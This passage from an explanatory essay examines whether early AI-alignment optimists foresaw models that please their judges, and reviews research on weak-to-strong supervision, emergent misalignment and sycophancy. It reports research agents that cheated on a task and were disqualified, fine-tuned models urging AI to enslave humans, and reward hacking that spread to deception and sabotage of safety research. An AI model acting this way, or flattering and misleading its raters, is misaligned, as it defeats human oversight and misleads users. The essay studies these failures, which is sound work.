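*d* also doesn't stay fixed once developers train a model to score well. The raters or the reward model then judge answers that the model produces, and the training favours answers that get more approval than they deserve. If this raised *d* from 2% to 20%, the number of labels in the first row would fall from 830 to 83.

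Finally, real training adjusts a network's connections a little at a time rather than comparing whole hypotheses. It might strengthen the concept of values early on, with little pressure to replace it later, which would support Wentworth's argument. But the hypothesis that best predicts the labels need not be what the system pursues, as with Hubinger and colleagues' learned objectives.

### Kosoy's version

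In her review of the post, Kosoy thought the idea was more valuable as a technique that developers could use on purpose, and she had little interest in whether alignment would happen by default. She restated the idea as a claim about labelled data. A system must predict a constant stream of observations but only occasionally receives a label. Learning a complicated rule from labels alone takes a great many of them. But if the rule is short once the system understands what it has been observing, the system can learn most of what it needs from the plentiful observations. She was confident that someone could make this claim rigorous.

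A standard result in learning theory gives an idea of the possible saving. Suppose the labels contain no errors and a learner finds a rule of *L* bits that fits all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong on less than a share ε of new cases, provided that the number of labels is at least

(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To be 99% sure of an error rate below 5%, a learner would need about 139,000 labels for a rule of 10,000 bits. If pretraining reduced the rule to 100 bits, it would need about 1,500. (These lengths are invented too. Nobody knows how long a description of human values would be in either case.)

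Kosoy objected that because pretraining never reduces the number of labels needed to zero, the system still needs an assumption about how the labels relate to human values, and that assumption can be wrong in all the usual ways. The formula guarantees agreement with whatever produced the labels, so if raters produced them, the system learns from the 1,500 labels what raters approve of. Pretraining also reduces the number of labels needed to learn what raters approve of.

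Kosoy also worried about hypotheses that predict every observation correctly but are badly wrong about things nobody can observe. In an extreme example, no label would count against the hypothesis that the user is acting a part, as in *The Truman Show*, and secretly has completely alien values. Wentworth thought such hypotheses would matter less than she feared, because any that departed from the best prediction would lose influence over the system. Kosoy replied that a little influence might be enough for one irreversible act.

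### Eighty texts

In June 2021, OpenAI published work that seemed to show a little data could be enough. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) adjusted GPT-3's behaviour with just 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down the positions they wanted the model to take in eight sensitive areas, such as violence, health, relationships and terrorism. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and only ten dealt with areas where the model had done badly.

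They trained GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on these texts. For comparison, they trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, in case any well-written text would have the same effect. They then tested all the models in three ways:

- The models answered 40 new questions, and an automatic tool estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic.
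- Three people, who did not know which model had written an answer, rated the same answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position.
- In a separate test, the models completed openings such as "People would describe her as", and the researchers looked at the words they most often used for people of different genders, religions and races.

Training on the 80 texts lowered toxicity and raised the human ratings at every model size, and both effects were greatest in the largest models. The largest model went from being the most toxic before this training to the least toxic afterwards. The control models were less toxic than the originals but more toxic than the retrained models. On most tests of general ability, the retrained model scored within one percentage point of the original.

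Ratings improved much more on some subjects than on others. The average rose from 3.04 to 4.23 for relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 for politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. Some new biases replaced old ones in the models' choice of descriptive words. The retrained models were less likely to describe women by their anatomy, for example, but sometimes called them tomboys.

Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no close equivalent in the training texts. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was drawing on similar writing from its pretraining, which is how Wentworth expected a small amount of data to work. They also suggested that as models grew exponentially, the number of examples needed for the same change would fall linearly.

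But the same explanation led them to say that the method could in theory make GPT-3 support nearly any position. If so, the model had no special leaning towards good values, and the 80 texts picked out the ones that a few people at OpenAI had chosen. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) makes the related point that the values of the engineers, the writers and the people who judge the answers all affect the result.

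The experiment also provides little evidence about the upper edge of the window. The model imitated carefully written answers for two passes through a tiny dataset. Training never rewarded it for a rater's approval, so it had no opportunity to learn a rater's weaknesses.

### Fourteen conversations

Solaiman and Dennison wondered whether examples placed in the model's prompt would work as well as training on them. Six months later, researchers at Anthropic reported testing something similar in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Before each new request, they placed 14 sample conversations in which a person asks for help and an assistant replies helpfully, honestly and harmlessly. The prompt didn't change the model itself, which had been trained to continue text. After those conversations, the most likely continuation was another good answer.

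The benefits grew with model size and carried over to a range of tests, and large models lost none of their ability. So a large pretrained model evidently had a usable concept of a helpful assistant, and about a dozen examples were enough to bring it out.

This is better evidence that the model had learned the concept than that it had adopted it as a goal. The same model would have continued 14 conversations with a swindler just as readily. Prompting also involves no scoring, so nothing in the method favours answers that only look good. The two small-data results of 2021 therefore fit Wentworth's lower edge very well, but neither tested what happens when a model is trained for a long time on flawed labels.

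### Weak teachers and strong students

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues directly tested whether imperfect feedback could be enough in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could supervise systems much more capable than themselves, so they had a small language model supervise a large one as a stand-in. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model would do better than the small one if the labels drew out abilities it already had, but not if it only imitated the small model.

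To measure this, Burns and colleagues also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, which shows the best result it can reach. They then calculated the share of the gap that the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best result − teacher)

In one side experiment, an old network called AlexNet labeled images correctly 56.6% of the time. A stronger network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, which closed about 42% of the gap (7.6 of 18.3 points). The stronger network had seen no labels in pretraining, so it could not have learned the answers there.

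The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Across 22 language tasks, including some on ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. This is a striking result for the optimists, since the students were trained only to match their teachers.

The students did much worse at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, the task closest to feedback training. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They didn't know why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks. They also didn't train a model against the resulting scores, so they couldn't say how reliable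 the scores would remain under optimisation.

### When the student copied the mistakes

When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once, because it had started to learn its teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But the researchers had to check against the correct answers to find that peak, and people supervising a superhuman system would not have those answers.

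Wentworth's window would show up as this rise and fall, because the student first uses the concept it already has and later learns how its teacher departs from that concept.

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number of mistakes the same. In one test, the teacher was a simple classifier that used only some of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce every error exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the teacher's labels. The student recovered only to about the teacher's level, because it corrected the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

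They also made imitation trivially easy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's answer and asked for the student's opinion. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to a *k* close to zero, which leaves no window.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues also improved some results by adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works only if the student's initial answers are usually right, and it did not help on every task.

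They warned that the larger students' resistance might not last. Their models had never learned to predict the output of small language models, whereas a future system will have read an enormous amount about what people think and say, so human errors may be very easy for it to imitate. This is probably the most important difference between the experiment and the situation the optimists had in mind, because a model that learns about values from human text also learns about the people who will judge it.

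### Follow-ups to 2026

Later work supports Wentworth's assumption that pretraining has to come first. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on hundreds of pretraining snapshots from two families of language models. Early snapshots could not surpass a weak teacher. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly during pretraining, and it correlated with how far the model represented concepts as single directions in its internal activity. This is good evidence that simple embeddings help a model use poor labels.

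The same study has a theorem about where the improvement stops. Let **v** be the correct setting of the student's parameters and **w** its current setting, and let *r* be the distance between them. If pretraining has already brought **w** close enough to **v**, then training on the weak labels satisfies

(gradient) · (**w** − **v**) ≥ μ*r*² − φ*r*

If the left-hand side is positive, a small training step moves the student towards the truth. The constant μ measures how strongly the correct answer attracts the student, and φ measures the teacher's systematic bias. The right-hand side is positive only while *r* is greater than φ/μ. Once *r* falls to φ/μ, the theorem no longer guarantees progress, and more labels from the same teacher do not reduce φ. Yao and colleagues describe the result as an early improvement followed by a plateau.

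Other researchers have tried to explain why students surpass their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. In line with the third explanation, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends avoiding too much training on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a second model to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct and gives the student only those.

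The most striking results come from an experiment in which AI systems did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

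One of their methods, which recovered 78%, makes use of the kind of learning that worried Wentworth. It builds an explicit model of the teacher's mistakes, estimating how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example. It then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction, relying more on the prediction where the teacher is unreliable. So learning how the labels came about need not be harmful. A system can use its model of the teacher to correct the labels if it keeps that model separate from its model of the truth. The danger arises when training rewards a system for predicting the labels and gives it no reason to keep the two separate.

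The agents reached 97% with the help of accurate feedback of a kind that people supervising a superhuman system would lack. The student never saw the correct labels, but the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and received a score based on those labels each time. The best method did carry over to other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

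When Wen and colleagues tried the error-modelling method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The strong model's own preferences between answers were too weak to use for correcting the labels. The researchers suspected they had asked for those preferences too crudely, so the result does not show that the method cannot work at that scale.

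The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the student judge whether a program was correct, but it ran the program and read off the result instead. The researchers had tried hard to remove such shortcuts beforehand, and they caught and disqualified these entries.

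### When a little data points the wrong way

If a few examples can bring out a concept the model already has, they can also bring out one that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

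In a control experiment, the people in the examples said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. Training on the same code did not have this effect, so the code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would put flaws into a stranger's program without saying so.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that was most active on pretraining text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore its earlier behaviour.

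In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why models trained on harmful medical advice become bad in general, not just about medicine. They could produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training favoured the general solution, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model. In terms of the toy calculation, "be a bad assistant" took fewer bits than "be a good assistant, except about medicine".

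These findings support Wentworth's view that a small amount of training makes use of concepts from pretraining. They count against his hope that flawed labels would do little damage as long as most of them agreed with human values. In the toy calculation, a mistake in the labels affects only the cases it covers, but if the model learns a broad trait from the mistake, that trait can affect everything else the model does.

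The same thing can happen with rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a high score. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive people and to sabotage research on AI safety. Most of this wider misbehavior disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated and was still rewarded for it, but cheating with permission no longer implied anything about what sort of assistant it was. A rater's score alone doesn't include such an explanation, so developers who use flawed ratings cannot assume that the model will treat the flaws as isolated mistakes.

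## Did the optimists foresee machines that please their judges?

People who rate a model's answers make mistakes, and training can teach the model to exploit those mistakes. Wentworth warned of something like this in 2020. Other optimists wrote about machines that fake their values, behave well only while someone can punish them, or tamper with their own scores. Only some of these warnings apply to a chatbot that tells people what they like to hear.

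An author who does not mention a danger has not predicted that it won't happen. This matters most for short texts such as Russell's essay for Edge, which is about a page long and which he did not offer as a list of everything that could go wrong.

A warning about deception also differs from a warning about flattery, because the two predict different behaviour under testing. A machine with a hidden goal behaves well while people are watching and badly once they stop, so testers could catch it by comparing its conduct inside and outside the laboratory. That comparison would miss a machine that seeks approval, which does its damage while people are watching. The rater sees the false date for the bridge and gives it a high mark, and the machine would give the same date outside the laboratory.

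An author therefore foresaw approval-seeking if he described, under any name, a system that does what its judges like instead of what they would want if they knew more.

### Keeping whatever looks right

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth warned about developers who try many training objectives and keep whichever systems seem to work. Even if none of the objectives rewarded systems for looking good, developers would reward it by choosing which systems to keep. He described this as the proxy problem recurring one level above the training objective.

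A small calculation with invented numbers shows why more attempts don't help. Suppose one attempt in ten produces a system that really does what people want, and that such a system always passes the developers' checks. A share *f* of the other systems also passes, because they look right. If the developers keep trying until something passes, the chance that they end up with a good system is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*f*)

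If a third of the bad systems pass, the chance that a passing system is good is 25%. If one in fifty passes, it is about 85%. More attempts don't change this chance. They only make it more likely that some system will pass. Better checks would help, but Wentworth pointed out that his scenario has no built-in way to detect deception. The problem gets worse if the developers adjust the training after each failure until the system passes the same checks, because they are then training it to pass.

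He also thought the fault could grow from one generation to the next. If people ask a system that tries to look aligned to design its successor, the successor will be even better at fooling them. This is one reason he valued a system that had really adopted human values far more than one that was merely not immediately disastrous.

Wentworth gave no separate probability for this failure, but he said it was the main way he expected the feedback step to go wrong if people could iterate. His essay arguing for alignment by default is therefore also one of the clearest early forecasts of approval-seeking.

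### Advice that people like

Drexler had a similar worry in 2019 about AI systems that only give advice, which might seem safe because they cannot act. If developers score such a system by what happens in the world, it gets no credit for good advice that the client ignores, so the scoring rewards it for persuading her. Drexler expected a system like this to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks.

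His remedy was to score the advice by what would happen *if* the client took it. Let *q* be the chance that she accepts, *V* the value of the result if she does, and *V*₀ the value if she doesn't. An adviser judged on actual results maximises

*qV* + (1 − *q*)*V*₀

Whenever *V* is greater than *V*₀, it can improve its score by raising *q*. Drexler's adviser maximises *V* alone, so it gains nothing by making her more likely to agree.

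Suppose a new boiler would save a household £500 a year. An honest description that mentions the boiler's noise persuades four households in ten, while one that omits the noise persuades nine in ten. If the developers score the adviser on actual savings, its average score per household is £200 with the honest description and £450 with the other, so it learns to omit the noise. Under Drexler's rule, it scores £500 either way. Drexler also wanted advisers to offer several options with their costs and risks, and to leave the choice to the client.

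The rule works for a single client whose circumstances are fixed. It is harder to apply across many clients, because developers would probably have to estimate *V* from the people who took the advice. An adviser could then improve its figures by discouraging difficult clients from taking its advice, much as a surgeon can improve her survival rate by turning away the sickest patients.

A larger difficulty is that somebody has to measure *V*. If the measure is how satisfied the client feels afterwards, the adviser has no reason to talk her into anything but still has a strong reason to please her. In the bridge question, the rater's choice between two answers is itself the score, and nobody decides whether to accept advice, so Drexler's rule would not change the outcome unless the developers also found another way to score answers.

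Drexler did not expect good design to win automatically. He wrote that if developers compete and measure success by demand, the incentives are perverse and may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". The most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. Elsewhere in his report he gave the example of foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of their effect on health. He thought that without effective counter-pressure, competition would often favour AI systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, as it already did.

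This is a prediction about markets, whereas Wentworth's was about developers choosing among their own systems. But a user who switches to an assistant she likes better acts much like a rater. Russell had hoped that customers would drive out robots that put the cat in the oven. Customers can reject such robots and still reward an assistant that praises their business plans, because they enjoy the praise.

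Drexler apparently did not connect this danger with his own proposal, about ten pages earlier, to train models of human approval. There he favorably cited a 2017 experiment by Christiano and others, in which a system learned difficult tasks from a model of what a human observer would approve of. The experiment used an early form of the method that later made raters' mistakes so important. Drexler's fears about appealing advice apply to this method, since a system that learns from predicted approval is rewarded for being appealing.

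### Changing the judge

Some authors considered the more extreme possibility that a machine would change its judges, not just please them. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) proposed using dead people as judges because no machine could manipulate them.

In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote that he thought understanding human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. He could not see why it would be technically difficult to make a machine follow an ethics it understood. He suggested choosing admirable people who were dead, whose biographies the machine would have read on the web, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people because Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate the preferences of living judges. Davis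 meant the rule as a minimum standard that would stop a machine from killing or enslaving people, and did not propose it for everyday decisions.

A machine can't flatter the dead, but it has to predict their verdicts because nobody can ask them. If developers train it by rating those predictions, living people become the judges again, and the machine would learn what they believe Eleanor Roosevelt would have thought. The developers could avoid this by relying only on what the machine had learned from reading. But then a planner that searched hard for actions the imagined Roosevelt wouldn't object to would tend to find the cases where the prediction was wrong.

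Davis also argued that we should expect a superintelligence to have a good understanding of what people consider moral, because a master manipulator would need one. That understanding alone is not reassuring, since a machine could use it to manipulate people.

Loosemore dismissed the story of a machine that rewires its programmers' brains to make them say yes, because a machine ordered to ask first should ask before doing that. His objection doesn't rule out a milder version, in which the machine asks first but words the question so that the programmers will agree. An order to ask doesn't require the question to be honest, so the machine might describe the dopamine drip as a voluntary treatment for distress and leave out that nobody ever chooses to stop.

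Russell told Quanta Magazine that it would be relatively easy to prove that the Atari program could never change its goal of raising the score. It would be harder to prove that a machine able to act in the real world would never change the mechanism that presents the score to it, and he considered this a serious problem. He did not apply this point to feedback training in the interview, but there a person is part of that mechanism. A machine that wins her over with an exact but false date is tampering with its score, much as the Atari program would be if it opened the games console.

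The kind of machine he had in mind may explain why. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot learns by observing people, not from scores they give it. It sees its owner look happy after her coffee and treats this as evidence of what she values. If its aim is to serve those values, tricking her into smiling gains it nothing and makes its evidence less reliable. A researcher picturing that robot has less reason to worry about flattery than one picturing a chatbot and a panel of raters.

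In the Edge essay, Russell imagined cautious machines that talk with people at length to find out "what we really, really want". He did not discuss whether such a machine might steer the conversation or tell people what they would like to hear about themselves. The rest of the essay does not address approval-seeking either, which makes it the only text here that omits the subject.

### Faked values and enforced values

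Goertzel did consider that a machine might only pretend to share human values, but he expected this to be too much work for one with little computing power to spare. In his IEET essay, he also wrote that by not "faking it" he meant the machine would be very unlikely to depart wildly from human values, even if it had a good opportunity to do so without bad consequences for itself.

This is a good definition of a machine without a hidden agenda, but an approval-seeking machine can meet it. Such a machine may not want to do anything wild, and people praise its small departures from what they want. Goertzel's safeguards have the same gap. He imagined a person who upgrades her own brain and lets close friends undo any change that seems to go radically against their shared values. A machine improving itself would likewise reverse obviously bad changes. Neither safeguard would catch a change that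 people enjoyed, such as becoming a little more agreeable each year. He did not discuss flattery, or what a machine would learn from teachers who were consistently wrong.

Sotala came closer in 2015, in a passage on what he called human enforcement. He suggested that many people may never really internalise humane values, and may behave decently because society rewards some conduct and punishes the rest. He cited the saying that power corrupts, and David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which argues from history that powerful people behave well only when others can hold them to account. While it is no cleverer than its makers, a machine might likewise learn that certain actions are rewarded, then drop those actions as it gains power. Sotala's examples of such actions included giving specific answers to questions about its values.

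A machine that chooses such answers for their effect on the questioner is seeking approval. But Sotala's machine goes wrong when enforcement weakens, and he assumed that it would behave as people want until then. Flattery occurs even when enforcement is at full strength, because the enforcers are rewarding the wrong thing. Closer supervision by the same people would keep his machine behaving well for longer, but it would make the bridge answers worse.

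### Would people notice and fix it?

Shah expected most dangers to show up early, in a mild form, and researchers to deal with them. This is the main support for his estimate of a roughly 90% chance of avoiding human extinction, which covers only extinction caused by AI working against people. When he gave AI Impacts this figure, he said it felt too confident.

*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019), a short summary by one of the interviewers, soon broadened the estimate to the chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". That is a much larger claim, because an assistant that flatters millions of people into bad decisions is unsafe even if it does not cause extinction.

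Shah reasoned that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in catastrophic ones, and developers will learn from the small failures instead of patching over them. If AI instead went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more. He thought extinction would almost certainly involve deception, since people would switch off a machine that openly worked against them. He strongly expected that people would first catch some machine in a less harmful deception.

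An interviewer asked whether developers might see the early signs and misread them. Shah found it strange to suppose that nobody would notice a system deliberately hiding information. He expected people to ask why the information had not come up, and to investigate. But he conceded that they might not be able to tell that the system was hiding it to get a better reward, and said he had no particular argument against this. His concession applies to much approval-seeking, since a model that omits an awkward fact because raters prefer answers without it looks much like one that omits it by mistake.

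Shah's argument is less comforting about lesser failures than the 90% suggests, because it requires them to happen so that developers can learn from them. He cited fairness as a precedent. Researchers noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, and much research followed. Companies kept using the systems meanwhile, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. If flattery followed the same pattern, flattering systems would be in wide use while researchers worked on the problem.

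One of his reasons for confidence also applies poorly to flattery. He expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. A company has no similar reason to avoid selling an assistant that flatters its customers, and if Drexler was right about competition, it may do better by selling one.

The problem is also harder to notice, at least for the person concerned. The woman who asked about the bridge got a date and is content. A researcher could find the problem in an afternoon by checking a thousand such answers against the town archive, so Shah's hope is reasonable for faults that somebody has thought to measure. It is weaker for questions that can't be checked against records, such as whether an assistant's advice about a marriage was good.

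Shah also mentioned a way to lose control that involves no deception. People might hand over more and more of the economy to systems that do the work better, until people no longer have much say in it. He left this scenario out of his estimate. Systems that are good at seeming trustworthy would presumably speed up the handover.

### The texts compared

The table sorts the texts by how close each author came to describing approval-seeking. "In another form" means that the author described a related failure, whether or not he thought it likely.

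| Text | Closest warning | What the author expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, *Alignment By Default* (2020) | A system optimised to look as if it works | The main failure, if people can iterate | Foresaw it, thought it likely |
| Drexler's report (2019) | Advice optimised for its appeal | Competition will often favour it | Foresaw it, thought it likely |
| Davis (2014) | Manipulation of living judges | Dead judges avoid it | In another form |
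| Loosemore (2014) | Programmers rewired to say yes | Incoherent | In another form |
| Russell in Quanta Magazine (2015) | Tampering with the score | A serious problem for machines that act in the world | In another form |
| Goertzel's IEET essay (2015) | Faked values | Harder than having real ones | In another form |
| Sotala (2015) | Values that last only while people enforce them | Possible | In another form |
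| Shah in AI Impacts (2019) | Deception and hidden information | Early signs, then correction | Expected people to notice and fix it |
| Russell's Edge essay (2015) | None | No prediction | Silent |

The two authors who expected machines to please their judges were among the last to write, but the idea was not new. In 2015, Soares described a machine that abandons its operator's friend and reports that the friend is safe.

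### Those who named it directly

In 2020 and 2021, researchers who were less sure that alignment would be easy described the failure much more precisely. Christiano's 2020 essay on "inaccessible information" starts from facts that nobody can check. A trainer can check what Alice will say next, but not what she is thinking. A model that predicts her words well probably has some representation of her thoughts. To get the model to describe them, the trainer rewards answers that are correct when they can be checked and otherwise plausible.

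The model can learn to report its picture of Alice's mind, or it can learn to give whichever answer would most please the trainer. Christiano thought the second might well be simpler to learn. The model can already predict things that people can check, including the trainer's reaction, but it would need new machinery to put its picture of Alice's mind into words.

A weak model would do badly with the swap, because it doesn't understand its trainer well enough. Christiano expected that once models reached human level, the swap would score at least as well as honesty, and better whenever the truth looked slightly wrong to the trainer. This weakens Shah's inference from early good behaviour, since early models might be fairly honest only because they are poor at guessing what people want to hear. Shah knew the argument by then, as he had summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter.

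Christiano also considered a point much like Goertzel's. To please a trainer, a model has to work out what is true and then decide what to say, which takes more computing than saying what is true. He agreed that this might help but did not see how to make use of it. Developers who trained for the model that needs the least computing, instead of the simplest model, might end up with a less capable one.

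In a September 2021 guest post for the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra explained the danger with an analogy that needed no technical knowledge. In it, you are an eight-year-old whose parents have left you a trillion-dollar company. You have to hire an adult to run it and look after you, with no references and no trusted grown-up to advise you. Some applicants are saints, who want to help you. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of your instructions. Others are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

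Cotra compared people who train a powerful model to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a company, since they mostly judge the model by its outward behaviour. If the child asks applicants to explain their plans, the child will pick the plan that sounds best to a child. If the child shows applicants how an eight-year-old would decide and hires the one who copies this most closely, the company will be run that way. A trial period favours whoever makes the child happiest while it lasts.

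Her sycophants include every kind of approval-seeker, and they can do more than flatter. A financial adviser model that wins approval by making its clients money might put them into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns are excellent. A journalism model that wins approval through readership might invent stories and fabricate video interviews to support them.

Cotra was much less confident than Shah about correction. People will sometimes discover the trick and mark it down, but she thought it very unclear whether this would turn the sycophant into a saint or teach it to hide the trick better. Suppose an exaggeration earns one point when nobody notices and loses five when somebody does. If the chance of discovery is *c*, it earns 1 − 6*c* points on average, which is positive whenever *c* is below one in six. The penalty therefore rewards hiding exaggeration better as much as it rewards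 giving it up where discovery is likely.

Cotra also set out the optimists' replies. Rewarding honest answers where people can check them might make a model honest everywhere, because a general habit of honesty may be the easiest thing for training to produce. Developers could also reward sycophantic models for exposing one another, which should work on models that seek approval, though not on schemers. She leaned towards the pessimists but called her view fairly unstable. When a reader asked whether sycophants would come from a flawed training objective or from a model that failed to learn a sound one, she said she had imagined the first, assuming naive reinforcement learning from human feedback.

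Three months later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the problem into a technical puzzle. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture, the AI must somehow represent the tampering, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

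They therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions, using simple cases where people are sure of the truth. Two different kinds of reporter would answer these cases correctly. A "direct translator" puts what the system knows into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. When a plan fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

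If the people who label the training cases never make a mistake, the two reporters score the same. If the video misleads them into getting 10 of 1,000 labels wrong, the translator matches 990 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000. Careful labelling can therefore remove the simulator's advantage but can't give the translator one. The upper edge of Wentworth's window presents the same difficulty. More cameras would help for a while, but the owners would have to keep adding them to guard the diamond against their own security system.

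Christiano and colleagues described the human simulator as a possible failure, not as a forecast. They would propose a training method and then look for any plausible case in which it would fail, however unlikely. They said it was not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. They were also fairly hopeful, and expected that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem is hard.

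## What happened when language models were trained on human approval?

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published some of the first measurements of sycophancy in language models, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models a user's opinion on a disputed political, philosophical or research question, then asked the models that question. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), they found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency.

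Nobody had yet rated those pretrained models' answers, so they could not have learned to agree by winning approval. They had only learned to predict text, and a good deal of text consists of people agreeing with each other. Someone who writes on a gardening forum that slugs hate coffee grounds will mostly hear from others who think so too, and a model that predicts the replies well has learned that agreement tends to follow a stated opinion. The writing that Russell hoped would teach machines human values also includes a lot of flattery by people who had something to gain from it. So imitating text can teach a model to flatter, even without human ratings, and better raters would not remove that source of flattery.

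Other researchers got different results. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test and found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's pretrained models, but clear sycophancy in later models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large pretrained versions of Google's PaLM, and further training increased it.

Opinion questions, such as those about taxation, have no agreed answer, so none of these tests could show whether a sycophantic model lacked the relevant knowledge or had it and acted otherwise. The optimists' case depends on which is true. If a model never learned the truth, training it on more text might help, but if it knows the truth and still tells the user something else, the text has taught it what it needed to know and the training of its behaviour has failed.

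### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues labelled features of the answers in a public collection of human preferences, then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Raters somewhat favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one.

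The researchers also tracked a 52-billion-parameter assistant as training raised its score from a reward model. It became more likely to give warmer feedback on texts that users said they liked and to change its answers to suit users' views. A third form of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, showed no clear trend.

Raters seem to favor agreement inconsistently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyses three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between datasets. The largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

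Even a small bias in the reward can have a large effect once a developer trains a model to maximise that reward. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. The best possible model under this rule multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β), up to a constant, where *r* is the answer's reward.

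Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good blunt one 55% of the time. By the formula used for the false bridge date, agreeableness adds log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, to an answer's score. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that gave each answer half the time before training would then give the agreeable one 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise traces the behaviour to a reward model's preference for agreement, which training amplifies.

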